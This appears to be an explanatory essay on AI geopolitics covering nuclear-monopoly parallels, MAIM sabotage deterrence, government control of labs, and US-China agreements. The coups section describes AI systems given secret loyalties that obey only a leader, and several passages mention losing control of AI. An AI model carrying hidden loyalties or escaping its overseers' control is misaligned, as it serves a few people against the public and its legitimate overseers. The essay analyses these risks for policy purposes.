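The available data don't yet show AI research speeding itself up in this way. Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, even though labs have been handing more of their research to AI. This is weak evidence about the future, because ten more points at the top of the scale may represent a much bigger change in what AI can do than ten points lower down, and a feedback loop may not show until AI can do every part of the research. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled in a year, which suggests some acceleration inside the labs.

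Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage is unlikely if progress stays gradual. Rivals would see the gap opening and have time to steal or copy the technology or interfere with its development, and knowledge would spread across borders. A leap big enough to give one country's government project a monopoly would also make that project most likely to lose control of its AI, because safety methods that worked on one generation of models might fail on the next, with little time to find new ones.

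Governments could limit a lead by law. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. With the growth rates assumed earlier, that would cap its lead at about 11 months. Such a law would work between American companies, but no American government would extend it to Chinese ones, and a government that owned the leading project might not apply it at all.

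### The American nuclear monopoly

A single country has had a monopoly on a decisive new technology before. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the monopoly lasted just over four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected it to last up to 20 years. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design that spies had passed to Moscow.

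The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than it might seem. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and needed days to assemble one. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States didn't carry them out. But it did shut out Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with any country, and Britain had to develop its own bomb.

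The United States also offered to give up the monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority could inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never adopted.

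The plan failed largely because Moscow would have had to open its territory and stop its research before Washington gave up its weapons. A country leading in AI would face the same suspicion if it asked others to stop first and promised to share later.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways that weaken the comparison. Atomic bombs didn't help physicists design better bombs, while AI can help with AI research, so an AI lead could grow in a way the nuclear lead couldn't. On the other hand, the Soviet Union spent years producing plutonium after its spies had delivered the bomb's design, while someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The bomb was also a secret government project with no customers, whereas companies sell AI to millions of people, including their rivals' engineers. Finally, no other country was within a year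 of building a bomb in 1945, but China's best models are already within a year of the American frontier.

### Sabotage by rivals

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think rivals would sabotage a bid for monopoly before it succeeded, because a government that won and kept control of its AI would have them at its mercy, and one that lost control might get them killed along with everyone else. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

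Rival states could begin with spying, then bribe insiders or hack the training run to spoil the model. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling systems and power supply of a data centre, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the defender couldn't prevent all this. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't protect against hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the standoff stable by agreeing not to fortify data centres, building them far from cities, and making clear which projects would provoke an attack.

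"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI because it could provoke sabotage. A satellite could easily spot a giant compound in the desert, and China would have little doubt about its purpose. A private lab with customers is more ambiguous. Government control could therefore make sabotage more likely even if it didn't change what the lab was building.

The theory has weak points. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. An ordinary training run and a bid for superintelligence may look the same from outside, so one government could attack too early and another too late. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, set back Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it. An AI lab that lost a data centre would still have its researchers and probably copies of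 its models.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. The nuclear record partly supports their doubt. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

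If the threat of sabotage works, no country will achieve a monopoly, so the fear that government control will produce one is misplaced. The danger would be a war over the attempt. If the threat doesn't work, a monopoly is easier to achieve, but a country that is behind in AI may not know that and may attack anyway.

### What the holder could do at home

Someone who wants to seize a country by force usually needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and many of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. The paper describes three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader. Someone who helped build the AI could give it a secret loyalty that it would keep after the army or government adopted it. A small group could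 keep the best models to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

Government control of a single lab makes some of these dangers worse. The president would command both the AI and the armed forces, and no rival lab would have the skill to check the models for hidden loyalties. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would lead people to build the system quickly and in secret, giving Congress and the public little chance to object. A country that entered the race to protect democracy could lose its own democracy as a result of winning.

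The argument assumes that AI can replace soldiers on a large scale. It can't yet, and a coup that relied on robots would need factories as well as software. But AI could help a leader long before then, for instance by watching every official for signs of disloyalty. Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country and to build others so that courts and legislators can stop them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and want independent experts to check for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that nobody has exclusive use of them. A government that controlled a lab could adopt all of these measures, but it would have to limit its own power.

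Some people think a private monopoly is the more immediate danger, since voters can't remove a lab's executives. Amodei recalls the East India Company, which started as a trading firm and came to rule much of India, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if progress were so fast that the first AGI project effectively became a world government. A private project would probably make its AI obey the chief executive or the company's governing bodies, and nobody designed those bodies to rule a country. Even if they worked perfectly, the largest shareholders would be in charge.

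For that scenario, the note favors a project led by governments. This doesn't contradict Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion, because the note proposes that several democratic governments share control and doesn't claim this would be best in every scenario. It also gives a reason to worry less about a private monopoly. The government can watch a company, already has an army, and can step in when the company becomes too powerful. But the power to step in would also let a president hurriedly take over a lab that was about to succeed, with no plan for sharing control.

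### Whether a democratic lead is safer than parity

Many people who accept that American dominance would be dangerous still prefer it to the alternatives. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines. He also thinks AI could make dictatorship permanent by letting a regime watch everyone and replace any soldier who might refuse an order. If he is right on both points, parity in AI with an authoritarian state would be a constant danger.

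Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies hold this power, rather than the United States alone. Members would share chips, chip-making machines and defences, and deny the hardware to adversaries. They would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs. Other countries could join by meeting the standards, and he hopes that all of them eventually will. He also favours working with China on safety, as long as the export controls stay.

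Aschenbrenner makes the strongest argument for a lead, which is that the country ahead can slow down without falling behind when the dangers are greatest. At parity, neither side can stop unless both do, and they may not trust each other enough to do that. Parity also wouldn't protect people inside authoritarian countries, since a government doesn't need the world's best AI to watch its own citizens.

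The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects that cooperation in Amodei's plan mostly means an alliance of like-minded countries that shuts others out. An offer to join once they have changed their system of government is unlikely to reassure China's leaders. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain robust military superiority. Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give Beijing good reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival.

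A coalition led by one country differs from a single-nation monopoly only to the extent that the other members can constrain the leader. If the United States had most of the computing power and all of the best labs, it could dominate its allies too. The allies have some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Forethought notes that countries like these could withhold key parts until the leader shared its models. They would need to do so before American factories could replace them, and they would probably get better terms if they negotiated now.

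The case for a lead also assumes that China is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it doesn't yet appear to be, and warn that the United States could provoke the race it wants to win. Outsiders can't be sure, because they would struggle to tell a secret Chinese programme from no programme. Those who call for American government control in response to a Chinese superintelligence project should therefore provide evidence that such a project exists.

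### Common rules, a shared project or an agreement with China

The least drastic alternative to a government-run lab is several labs under common rules. A central body could, for example, have to approve any large jump in capability. This lets competitors catch each other's mistakes and limits how much one president can control, but it leaves the race with China as it is. Forethought also mentions a hybrid, in which one project does only the initial training and safety testing, then has to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which adapt and sell them. That would end the most dangerous part of the race between American labs without leaving only one seller, but one project would still make the most important decisions.

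Several countries could also build AGI together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, but Hendrycks and colleagues say politicians have shown less interest in a joint project than in a national one. Forethought has discussed another precedent, the satellite organisation Intelsat. Following it would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. The United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the American member about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40%, so the United States accepted less power after joining as the dominant partner.

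The world-government note proposes copying the interim arrangement because nobody yet knows how to govern AGI well. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with large states getting more than small ones. If the shares weren't fixed, a country might gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. The governing coalition would exclude authoritarian states but offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, so that they had less reason to steal the models or attack the project.

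Such promises are hard to believe when the country making them is about to become much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores ways to make them credible, mostly by ensuring that the country would lose something by breaking them. A government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows, or use hardware that limits what a system can do. Either measure would have to be one that rivals could verify and the leading country could not quickly reverse. These measures are still mostly proposals.

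An agreement not to race would avoid the need for such promises. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does. They propose a trust dilemma, with these illustrative values. If both hold back, each gets 10. If one races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Racing alone is worth so little because the winner may provoke a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, a country should hold back when

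10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means when p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, very little trust is enough.

The result depends on how much a country thinks it would gain by racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that the other side would too. At 10 or more, it would race whatever it believed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments assume that superintelligence would be dangerous, which leaders who expect to control it easily would reject. Evidence about how dangerous it is may therefore do more to secure an agreement than appeals to trust.

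A country also needs a way to know whether the other is cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because the leading labs now use similar chips and data centres for research and for serving customers, and a model that writes software for a bank may also help design its successor. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect the code and report only whether a site had broken the rules, without revealing any secrets.

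The United States and China have started with much smaller steps. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

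A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, which matters if either government is prepared to sabotage the other's data centres. But it doesn't limit what anyone builds, and neither side has agreed to inspections. Washington and Moscow also began with a hotline, in 1963, and didn't agree to limit missile defences until 1972, when both had large arsenals and neither expected to win. Leaders who still hope for a decisive advantage in AI have less reason to accept limits, and a government that had just taken over its country's best lab might be especially likely to have that hope.
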